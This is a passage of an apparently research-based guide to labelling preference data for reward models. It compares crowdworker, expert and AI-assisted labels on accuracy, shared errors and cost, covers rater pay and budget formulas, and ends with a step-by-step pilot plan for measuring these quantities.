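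Other evidence suggests that MultiPref's crowd workers and experts do differ in a consistent direction. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Those figures cover only items on which a model kept its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Over all items, the differences were between 2 and 4 points, and two of the three could be due to chance. Jha suspects that the models learned crowd tastes from their training data, but has not tested this. A developer who reports that an AI judge agrees with humans should specify whether those humans were crowd workers or experts.

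### When differences cancel in an average

Experts and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, although they disagreed about individual answers. *PrefGen* (2025) reports that, in image generation, fifty Prolific participants preferred the same system as the experts did, by wider margins. A crowd may be enough to identify a system that is clearly better than its rivals.

Crowd labels are less reliable for ranking models with similar win rates. In Jha's analysis, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by up to 2.8 percentage points, so two models less than about four points apart could change places. Jha estimates a 28% chance that the switch would reorder a list of six models and an 86% chance for a list of ten. These estimates are rough because they assume evenly spaced win rates. Using the actual gaps between the six models raises the 28%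 estimate to about 60%.

Jha conjectures that reward-model training does not benefit from averaging, because it uses each label separately. This is probably too pessimistic about random errors, which partly cancel across many similar comparisons. Consistent differences between crowd and expert labels do not cancel, and the reward model learns them.

### What the raters disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences*, researchers read samples of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair of responses. About 1,000 crowdworkers labelled HelpSteer2 through Scale AI.

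| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The sorting took some judgement, and agreement between the researchers was moderate (kappa just under 0.6). But the table suggests that subject knowledge would settle only a minority of the disagreements. For example, a chemist can spot a wrong boiling point but has no special expertise in whether an answer needs headings.

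Expert knowledge can be a disadvantage when rating answers. In one MultiPref prompt, the user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asks what it means. One answer brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other is less technical. A physicist might prefer the first for its precision, but the second may suit the user better.

The HelpSteer2 crowdworkers agreed with one another more than MultiPref's mix of experts and crowdworkers did (weighted kappa of 0.39 versus 0.27), but this doesn't show that their labels were better. The HelpSteer2 crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing two answers directly, and some of their agreement may come from shared habits.

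MultiPref's separate ratings of each quality show more about where raters disagree. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied the rule that an answer wins if it scores higher on at least one quality and lower on none. When they used a rater's own scores, the rule contradicted that rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they used the average scores of the other three raters, it contradicted that choice in 28.8%.

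So on these pairs, raters mostly disagreed about which answer was more helpful, truthful or harmless. The rule can't rank two answers when one is more helpful and the other more truthful, so the test doesn't measure how often raters weigh those qualities differently. Raters may also choose a favourite first and fill in the other scores to match, which would make their scores look more consistent than they are. The analysis does not separate experts from crowdworkers.

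### Mathematics, code and facts

Many of these questions have an answer that a rater can check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of labelling them. The researchers, who work for Skywork AI, a company that builds reward models, relabelled part of the public preference data they collected. The table shows the share of new labels that matched the researchers' reference labels. "Objective" pairs have largely uncontroversial answers, and most concern facts, mathematics or code. "Subjective" pairs are open to dispute.

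| Source of the labels | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| People and language models together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The reference labels came from fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, who could use search engines and language models while they worked. Because AI assistance also shaped the reference, the test may favour assisted labels, which makes it harder to conclude that assistance makes people more accurate.

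Adding language models to human work raised agreement by six points on objective pairs but by only one point on subjective pairs. A plausible explanation is that an online search can confirm a date and running a program can show whether it works, but neither can show which of two jokes is funnier.

The last row needs a different explanation because the language models were shown similar pairs that the annotators had already labelled. On subjective pairs, this raised agreement from 77% to 84%, probably because the examples taught the models the annotators' tastes. A developer who wants to apply its own judgement to more pairs would welcome the higher agreement, but it is not evidence that the labels fit the public's preferences better.

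"People alone" also means trained annotators without AI tools. The experiment did not include an open crowd, so it can't show how volunteers would have done.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested labels by training a reward model on them. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team measured how much each set improved the model from its starting average benchmark score of 71.0.

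| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and written guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to which pairs the annotators happened to receive. The 3.2-point gain is too large for that explanation. Since the annotators were the same throughout, the improvement must come from what they could consult. Comparing unaided crowdworkers with experts who had reference works would confuse the effect of the people with the effect of their tools.

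Liu and colleagues note that most of the benchmarks take their correct answers from synthetic or automatic labels, which may again favour labels made with AI help. They therefore compared their reward models with human judgements on a private test set. On this set, the best one agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, but the company that built the model also made the test.

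Companies that sell labels profit from evidence that favors the raters they use, whether those are physicians or crowdworkers. Before relying on a seller's claim about how crowds compare with experts, a buyer should find out who made the reference labels and whether both groups judged the same pairs with the same tools.

### Specialist questions and the expert as a yardstick

Expertise should matter most in fields such as medicine, but neither dataset tests this well. MultiPref's prompts are mostly general requests. The Skywork annotators discarded pairs they could not judge, so the comparison omits many cases where a specialist would have seen something they missed. Liu and colleagues say that language models with tools are the only practical solution for such cases unless a developer pays for experts, but they did not compare the models with specialists.

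A developer in a specialist field therefore has to run its own comparison, with at least two specialists on each pair. One is not enough, because the crowd's agreement with a single specialist depends on the mistakes of both. If E is the rate at which two equally good specialists agree, and G is the rate at which the crowd agrees with a specialist, then

crowd accuracy = ½ + (G − ½) / √(2E − 1)

as long as everyone errs independently and each pair has a correct answer.

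Suppose the crowd matches a specialist on 75% of pairs and specialists match each other on 90%. The crowd is then right about 78% of the time and a specialist about 95%. In another field, the crowd matches a specialist on 70% of pairs and specialists match each other on 75%. The crowd is again right about 78% of the time, but a specialist is right 85% of the time. The crowd seems worse in the second field because the specialists it is compared with are less accurate.

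Experts can be wrong even on questions of fact, and the formula can overestimate their accuracy. Two doctors who learned the same outdated guideline will agree with each other and both be wrong. The formula counts their agreement as a sign of accuracy and gives a lower score to a crowd that knows the newer advice. For a sample of important pairs, specialists should cite a source that another specialist can check.

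### Errors that a crowd shares

Averaging labels from a large crowd cancels out independent mistakes, but not mistakes that most people make.

In a hypothetical dataset, a fifth of the pairs are misleading, for example because the wrong answer is worded confidently and the correct one is hedged. Each rater picks the better answer in 80% of the ordinary pairs but only 30% of the misleading ones.

| Raters per pair | Majority right on ordinary pairs | Majority right on traps | Right overall |
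|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 2% | 80% |

Adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer on the traps. Going from five raters to 25 raises overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, and no crowd of this kind can get much above 80%. One expert who is right on 85% of pairs, including the traps, would be more accurate than such a crowd of any size.

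Length and polish can mislead raters in real data. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier work in which raters favoured long answers on average, although individuals often disagreed about length. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers tended to prefer answers with web addresses, even when the addresses didn't work.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of how such tastes affect reward models. They trained a separate reward model on each of many public datasets and tested all the models the same way. Two of the datasets contain votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors, and two others, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, come from NVIDIA.

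| Training data | Predicting Chatbot Arena votes | Choosing correct answers | Resisting style | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 100,000 votes | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | 67.1 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5 | 55.9 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 68.2 |

Of the four models, the two trained on visitors' votes were the best at predicting such votes and at choosing correct answers. They did much worse on the style test, where the worse answer is sometimes more polished. This suggests that the visitors' main weakness was a shared preference for good presentation, not ignorance. However, the comparison is uncontrolled because the datasets also differ in prompts, answers and size.

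Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues added unfiltered comparisons from public datasets, but the average score of the resulting reward models rose only from 70.0 to 72.2. When they removed doubtful labels and reversed those that seemed wrong, the average reached 83.0. People who checked a sample of the reversals agreed with 92% of them. Nearly all of these comparisons contain text written by language models, and many of the labels are automatic too, so the experiment shows the limits of adding data in general rather than the limits of crowd labels.

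A better remedy for shared errors is to collect labels that don't contain the same errors. In the example with traps, a developer could send experts the pairs that have one confident answer and one hedged answer, or ask crowdworkers to check the central claim before they choose. To do either, the developer has to know what the trap is. One way to find out is to compare the crowd's majority with expert labels on a few hundred random pairs, then read the disagreements and look for a common feature.

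### Judging labels by the models they produce

Developers want a better model, so the most relevant test of labels is to train on them. Even this test can give conflicting results. Kaufmann and colleagues found that reward models trained on MultiPref best predicted held-out MultiPref labels after two passes through the data, but did better on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, after three. A developer relying on the held-out labels would therefore have stopped training earlier than one relying on the benchmark.

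They also used disagreement among raters without having to decide whether experts or crowdworkers were right. They trained the reward model to treat a preference as stronger when the four raters agreed, which raised its RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points and let it match ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Asking raters whether their preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

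Merging raters' votes into one label discards information about how they differed. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning, even on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Training on each label separately lowered this average to 58%.

None of these studies trained one reward model on expert labels and another on crowd labels for the same pairs. MultiPref would make this possible, since it has two expert labels and two crowd labels for every pair. A third model, trained on one expert and one crowd label per pair, would show how much results vary when the groups are mixed. Researchers would need to repeat each run several times, because small differences in scores can arise by chance.

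Researchers comparing a model trained on crowd labels with one trained on expert labels would need a test that neither group of raters had made. For facts and code, the test could consist of questions with answers that software can check. For conversation, it could use the choices of the people who will use the finished system. If the test used only labels from the two groups, each model would probably do best on the labels from its own raters, just as the models trained on Chatbot Arena votes were best at predicting Chatbot Arena votes.

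## What each kind of label costs and how to divide a budget

None of those studies trained separate reward models on crowd and expert labels for the same pairs, so a developer has to make its own estimate of the quality of each kind of label and weigh it against the price.

### What raters earn

Most published pay figures come from job advertisements, which often give only the top of a range. The lowest figures are for data work outside the richest countries. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports average pay of under $2 an hour in Brazil for many kinds of small tasks. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and up to $12.50 for Swahili in Tanzania. Those rates come from an essay by Julián Posada of Yale University, summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan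 IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British contractor who answered an Outlier advertisement in December 2024 and started on $15 an hour.

Screened contractors without a specialist subject earn more. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reported that Mercor, a company that recruits raters for AI developers, pays "generalists" $50 an hour. Mercor's own listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 to applicants with a master's degree or a few years of relevant experience. The average AI trainer earns about $31 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor compiled that average from job sites, and it benefits if its own rates look generous by comparison.

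Professionals cost several times as much. Recruiters advertise up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for physicists and $400 for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The top rates are unusual. Dagens PS reports that Mercor advertises $60 to $150 for lawyers and $110 to $250 for doctors. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story, mentions up to $150 for poets. A few people earn far more, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

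The table converts these rates into the wage for one comparison that takes five minutes.

| Rater | Hourly pay | Pay for a five-minute label |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker in a low-wage country | under $2 to $12.50 | under $0.17 to $1.04 |
| Worker on simple tasks, industry range | $12 to $25 | $1.00 to $2.08 |
| Trained contractor or screened generalist | $31 to $60 | $2.58 to $5.00 |
| Lawyer or doctor | $60 to $400 | $5.00 to $33.33 |

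Demand has moved towards the lower half of this table. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) describes Scale AI's move from a large workforce of low-skilled labellers towards better-paid contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS, so a developer can sometimes hire both kinds of rater from the same platform.

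A qualification doesn't guarantee a high rate. Of the four journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, two earned more from AI work than from journalism and two earned less. Rates can also fall. Infobae mentions a designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16.

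### From an hourly wage to a usable label

The wage for one comparison is only part of the cost, because the developer also pays for gold questions and for labels that fail the checks. The full cost is

cost of a usable label = (hourly cost × minutes / 60) / ((1 − gold share) × (1 − discarded share)) + fixed cost per rater / usable labels per rater

Suppose a crowdworker earns $15 an hour and takes five minutes per item, so each label costs $1.25. If a tenth of the items are gold questions and the developer discards a fifth of the remaining labels, 72% of the paid work is usable, and each usable label costs 1.25 / 0.72, or about $1.74. An expert who earns $60 an hour and works at the same speed costs $5 per label, or $5.54 per usable label if 5% of the items are gold questions and the developer discards 5% of the rest. $60 an hour is enough to hire a generalist or one of the cheaper lawyers,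 but not a doctor.

Recruitment costs belong in the last term of the formula. Mint reports that Mercor pays a $250 bonus for referring a new contractor, which adds 25 cents per label if the contractor supplies 1,000 labels and $2.50 if they supply 100. Interviews and tests add more, especially if few applicants pass. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, and this low rate helps to explain why it uses an AI interviewer. Crowdworkers need less screening but give fewer labels each. Half an hour of paid instruction costs $7.50 at crowd rates, which adds about 38 cents per label if the worker then supplies 20 usable labels.

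One supervisor at $40 an hour looking after 20 crowdworkers would add $2 to the cost of each hour of labelling and about 23 cents to the cost of each usable label. Companies that supply raters include supervision in their price. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays its experts over $4 million a day and that its annualized gross revenue reached $2 billion in June. If both figures describe the same period, experts receive about 73 cents of each dollar that clients spend, and a label that earns the expert $5 costs the client about $6.85.

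Some prices are low because workers do part of the job unpaid. The British contractor in AlgorithmWatch's investigation spent about 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training, which reduced his pay from $15 an hour to $11.25. A developer who paid for the training would spend a third more on wages, and the usable crowd label would cost $2.31. Outlier workers in Portugal, the United States and Germany estimated their real pay at about $4 to $7 an hour once they counted all unpaid time. Two workers also said they received nothing for a task if the timer ran out.

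Refusing to pay for discarded work lowers the apparent price in the same way, but it gives good raters a reason to leave and can lead to lawsuits. Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses, according to Infobae. They deny breaking the law, and the judge had not given the settlement final approval by 17 November 2026.

Cutting the time per item is another doubtful saving. A contractor told Bianet that a client had drastically shortened the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns. Going from five minutes to three would lower the cost of a usable crowd label from $1.74 to $1.04. But according to the reward model calculation below, the saving disappears if rushing lowers raters' accuracy from 65% to below about 62%.

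### Why volunteers' labels are not free

An open collection with unpaid volunteers still needs staff to build the website, answer questions, remove abusive text and investigate suspicious accounts. Suppose two employees do this for six months at $10,000 a month each, or $120,000 in total. In the running example, volunteers submit 200,000 labels. If 72% are usable, as with the paid crowd, each usable label costs 83 cents, about half the price of a paid crowd label. But the staff cost hardly falls when fewer people take part, so with only 50,000 submitted labels, each usable one would cost $3.33.

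Volunteers also decide for themselves whether to take part, so a developer who wants a representative result has to weight the volunteers' labels. In the earlier example with people over 65, weighting reduced the effective sample size to 69% of the number of labels collected. At that rate, paying 83 cents for each label collected works out to about $1.21 per label of effective sample size.

Volunteers' time has value even if the developer doesn't pay for it. At five minutes each, 200,000 labels take nearly 16,700 hours of work, worth $250,000 at the crowdworker's wage. Volunteers can stop at any point, and they may refuse the dull or unpleasant prompts on which the developer most needs labels. Collecting comparisons from a product's users also takes their time, and the developer has to generate a second answer for every comparison.

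### How many crowd labels replace one expert label

Suppose crowdworkers are right 65% of the time and experts 80%. The number of crowd labels needed to match one expert label depends on how the developer uses the labels.

A reward model learns from many pairs at once, and the close pairs are the hardest to learn from. Take a pair on which careful people would choose answer A 55% of the time. In the Crowd-BT model from the section on reliability, a rater reports this careful preference with a probability equal to their accuracy, and the opposite preference otherwise. An expert therefore chooses A with a probability of

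0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 53%

and a crowdworker with a probability of 51.5%. The crowdworker's labels lean towards A by 1.5 points, half as much as the expert's. Random error is almost the same for both, since both choose A about half the time. To detect a lean half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many labels. In general,

crowd labels per expert label = ((2 × expert accuracy − 1) / (2 × crowd accuracy − 1))²

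which is (0.60 / 0.30)² = 4 here. The number rises to about 5.7 on pairs where every careful person would choose A, because an expert's labels then also vary less.

If the developer needs a correct label for a particular pair, such as one in a test set, several crowdworkers have to vote on it. A majority of five is right 76% of the time and a majority of seven 80%, so it takes seven crowdworkers to match the expert.

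At $1.74 each, four crowd labels cost about $6.94 and seven cost about $12.15. The expert, at $5, is cheaper than either. But if the expert comes through a company that charges the markup estimated above and the crowd doesn't, the labels that train a reward model cost nearly the same from either source.

### When the crowd becomes cheaper

The table gives the break-even pay, above which an expert label costs more than the crowd labels that would replace it. It keeps the cost of a crowd label at $1.74 and the expert's time at five minutes.

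| Crowd accuracy | Expert accuracy | Crowd labels needed, reward model | Break-even expert pay | Crowd labels needed, majority vote | Break-even expert pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 9 | $188 an hour | 17 | $354 an hour |
| 65% | 80% | 4 | $83 | 7 | $146 |
| 70% | 80% | 2.25 | $47 | 5 | $104 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.44 | $30 | 3 | $63 |
| 65% | 90% | 7.1 | $148 | 17 | $354 |
| 75% | 90% | 2.6 | $53 | 7 | $146 |

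Mercor told CBS News that the jobs it recruits for pay an average of $105 an hour. At that rate, an expert label costs $8.75. If crowd raters are 65% accurate and experts are 80% accurate, the crowd is then cheaper for training a reward model, but an expert is still cheaper for a verdict on a single pair.

Small changes in the crowd's accuracy matter more than most changes in pay. Raising accuracy from 65% to 70% lowers the break-even expert pay for reward-model labels from $83 to $47, making the crowd cheaper than the $60 expert. A developer could pay crowdworkers up to about $27 an hour for that improvement before losing the benefit. Cheaper workers help only if their accuracy doesn't fall. At $7.50 an hour and 65% accuracy, four usable crowd labels cost $3.47, but at 60% the developer needs nine, which cost $7.81.

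All these numbers assume that raters make independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), n labels on the same pair are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, seven labels are worth about three, and no number of labels is worth more than five. A majority of five independent raters is right 76% of the time, so on this rough calculation a crowd of any size would fall short of the 80% expert. Experts share errors too, but this doesn't affect the comparison when each pair gets only one expert label.

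Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) also arrived at four workers, using a different method, in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. Six experts had scored newspaper headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers asked ten Mechanical Turk workers to score 100 of the headlines in the same way. They started with one worker's scores and averaged in more workers until the result agreed with the experts as well as a typical expert agreed with the others.

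Matching one expert took four workers on average. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten were not enough. The average of four is partly a coincidence, because numerical scores behave differently from choices between two answers. The variation between emotions is more useful to a developer today, since it suggests that no single ratio of workers to experts will suit every kind of prompt. The prices are out of date. The team paid $2 for all 7,000 scores, while 7,000 usable labels at $1.74 each would cost over $12,000.

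### More pairs or more labels per pair

A developer with a budget for 7,000 crowd labels can label 7,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs seven times. For training a reward model, it is usually better to label more pairs. On a close pair, the majority vote of seven raters beats chance by about 2.2 times as much as a single label does. A label's value grows with the square of this margin, so the majority vote is worth about 4.8 single labels, although the developer paid for seven. Training on the seven votes separately avoids this loss, but the model still trains on only a seventh as many prompts.

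New pairs also cost something to produce. When the aim is to estimate an average, such as how often a new model beats an old one, survey statisticians have a formula for the best number of labels per pair:

labels per pair = √((cost of a pair / cost of a label) × (variance between raters / variance between pairs))

A vote for the new model counts as +1 and a vote for the old one as −1. If raters are right 65% of the time and each model is better on half of the pairs, the average vote on a pair is +0.3 or −0.3. The variance between pairs is then 0.09, and the variance between raters on the same pair is 0.91. The formula gives about one label per pair if software generates both answers to an existing prompt for 20 cents, and between seven and eight if a specialist spends ten minutes writing the prompt for $10.

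Recent studies give reasons to repeat some labels anyway. Kaufmann and colleagues' reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs when it used agreement among four raters, but labelling 70 pairs four times takes 280 labels, compared with 100 for 100 pairs labelled once. Needing fewer pairs matters most when good prompts are scarce. Community Alignment has ten or more labels on only some of its prompts, for studying differences in taste. A developer could likewise label most pairs once and repeat the labels on only a tenth, to estimate raters' reliability and find divided opinions.

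The number of raters matters as well as the number of labels. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines, using one score per headline, either from a single expert or from the crowd. The crowd's scores gave better results on five of the seven scales. The researchers suggest this is because several people produced the crowd's scores, so no one person's habits dominated. This is weak evidence at most, because the program trained on only 100 headlines and its predictions were weak throughout. Still, it suggests that a developer collecting one expert label per pair should divide the pairs among several experts.

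### Dividing the work among crowds, experts and software

Break-even pay differs by subject, so using both crowdworkers and experts can cost less than using either alone. Suppose crowdworkers are right 75% of the time on everyday conversation but only 55% on medical questions, while suitable experts are right 80% of the time on both. For everyday conversation, a label from an expert paid $60 an hour costs $5, while the 1.44 crowd labels needed to replace it cost $2.50. For medical questions, it takes 36 crowd labels, costing $62.50, to replace one label from a doctor, who at $250 an hour costs $20.83 per label, a third as much.

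A budget of $100,000 might then look like this:

| Use | Spending | Labels | Value in expert labels | Value if the other group did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation, crowd | $50,000 | 28,800 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Medical questions, doctors | $38,000 | 1,824 | 1,824 | 608 |
| Pilot and gold questions, experts | $12,000 | see below | | |

The crowd covers a wide range of prompts and records the tastes of a wide range of people. This division works only when the developer can recognise a prompt's subject in advance, but a drug question can easily turn up in the middle of a casual conversation.

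Another way to find hard pairs is to collect two crowd labels on each pair and send it to an expert if the labels differ. If crowdworkers are right 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and the label they agree on is right 90% of the time. An expert who is also right 90% of the time labels the rest. At $8.75 per expert label, this method costs about $6.75 per pair and is as accurate as sending every pair to the expert, which costs $8.75 per pair.

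Escalating disagreements to experts can also waste money. Suppose crowdworkers are right 65% of the time and an expert who charges $5 per label is right 80% of the time. The crowdworkers disagree so often that the total is about $5.75 per pair, and the result is right only 79% of the time. One expert label would be cheaper and more accurate. Escalation also misses pairs on which crowdworkers make the same mistake, because they agree on those. To catch some of these errors, the developer should also send experts a random sample of the agreed pairs.

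Expert labels on gold questions can make the crowd's combined labels more accurate. Snow and colleagues used a small amount of expert-labelled data to measure how each worker tended to answer, then weighted the votes accordingly. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by about three on judging the order of events. Expert answers can also be reused. In the budget above, the crowd would answer gold questions about 4,000 times, so 200 expert-labelled questions would each appear about 20 times. A larger set would be harder for workers to memorise and share.

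Software is well suited to tasks it can check. For example, running code against tests is better than asking any rater whether the code looks right. When no such test exists, a language model can compare the answers. A comparison that uses 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at $5 per million costs one cent. If an expert also reviews 5% of the verdicts at $5 each, the average cost rises to 26 cents per comparison, which is far below the price of a crowd label.

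Collecting more AI labels does not make up for their errors, because the same model tends to repeat the same mistakes. The Skywork results provide more support for using language models to judge facts, mathematics and code, with people checking the doubtful cases, than for using them to judge taste. The developer should also store AI labels separately from human ones, so that people can later tell how much of the data reflects human preferences.

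### A pilot that measures the missing quantities

The calculations above depend on accuracies, times and rejection rates that a developer can't take from another project. A pilot can measure them:

1. Draw about 300 pairs at random from the material that the main collection will cover. If some subjects may need experts, draw a separate sample for each, since an average over all subjects would hide the difference.
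2. Have two specialists settle the correct answer to each pair, with sources where possible. At ten minutes each and $60 an hour, this costs $6,000. Set aside pairs that depend on taste, because accuracy has no meaning for them. The clearest of the others can serve as gold questions later.
3. Give every pair to five crowdworkers and two experts who did not help to set the answers. Use the same instructions and the same tools for both groups. At the prices above, the crowd costs about $2,600 and the experts $3,000.
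4. Record all the time that each group spends, including training and reading the instructions, and divide the total cost by the number of submitted labels. Record how many applicants fail the screening and what it costs to find each rater.
5. Apply the checks planned for the main collection and count how many labels from each group survive.
6. Calculate each group's accuracy, then test for shared errors. Five independent raters who are each right 65% of the time should produce a correct majority on 76% of pairs. If the actual figure is 70%, the raters share mistakes, and the formula for independent errors is too favourable to the crowd.
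7. Put the results into the formulas as ranges. Even with independent errors, 300 pairs give accuracies of 65% and 80% a margin of two to three percentage points. The estimate of four crowd labels per expert label could then be anywhere from 2.7 to 5.9, which puts the crowd's cost between about $4.70 and $10.20, compared with $5 for the expert.
8. If the two prices are close, spend equal amounts on crowd and expert labels for a few thousand pairs, train a small reward model on each set, and test both on the specialists' answers. Repeat the training several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.
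9. Measure the same quantities again after the first tenth of the main collection. Workers get faster with practice and may become careless, and the people who join a large project may differ from those who took part in the pilot.
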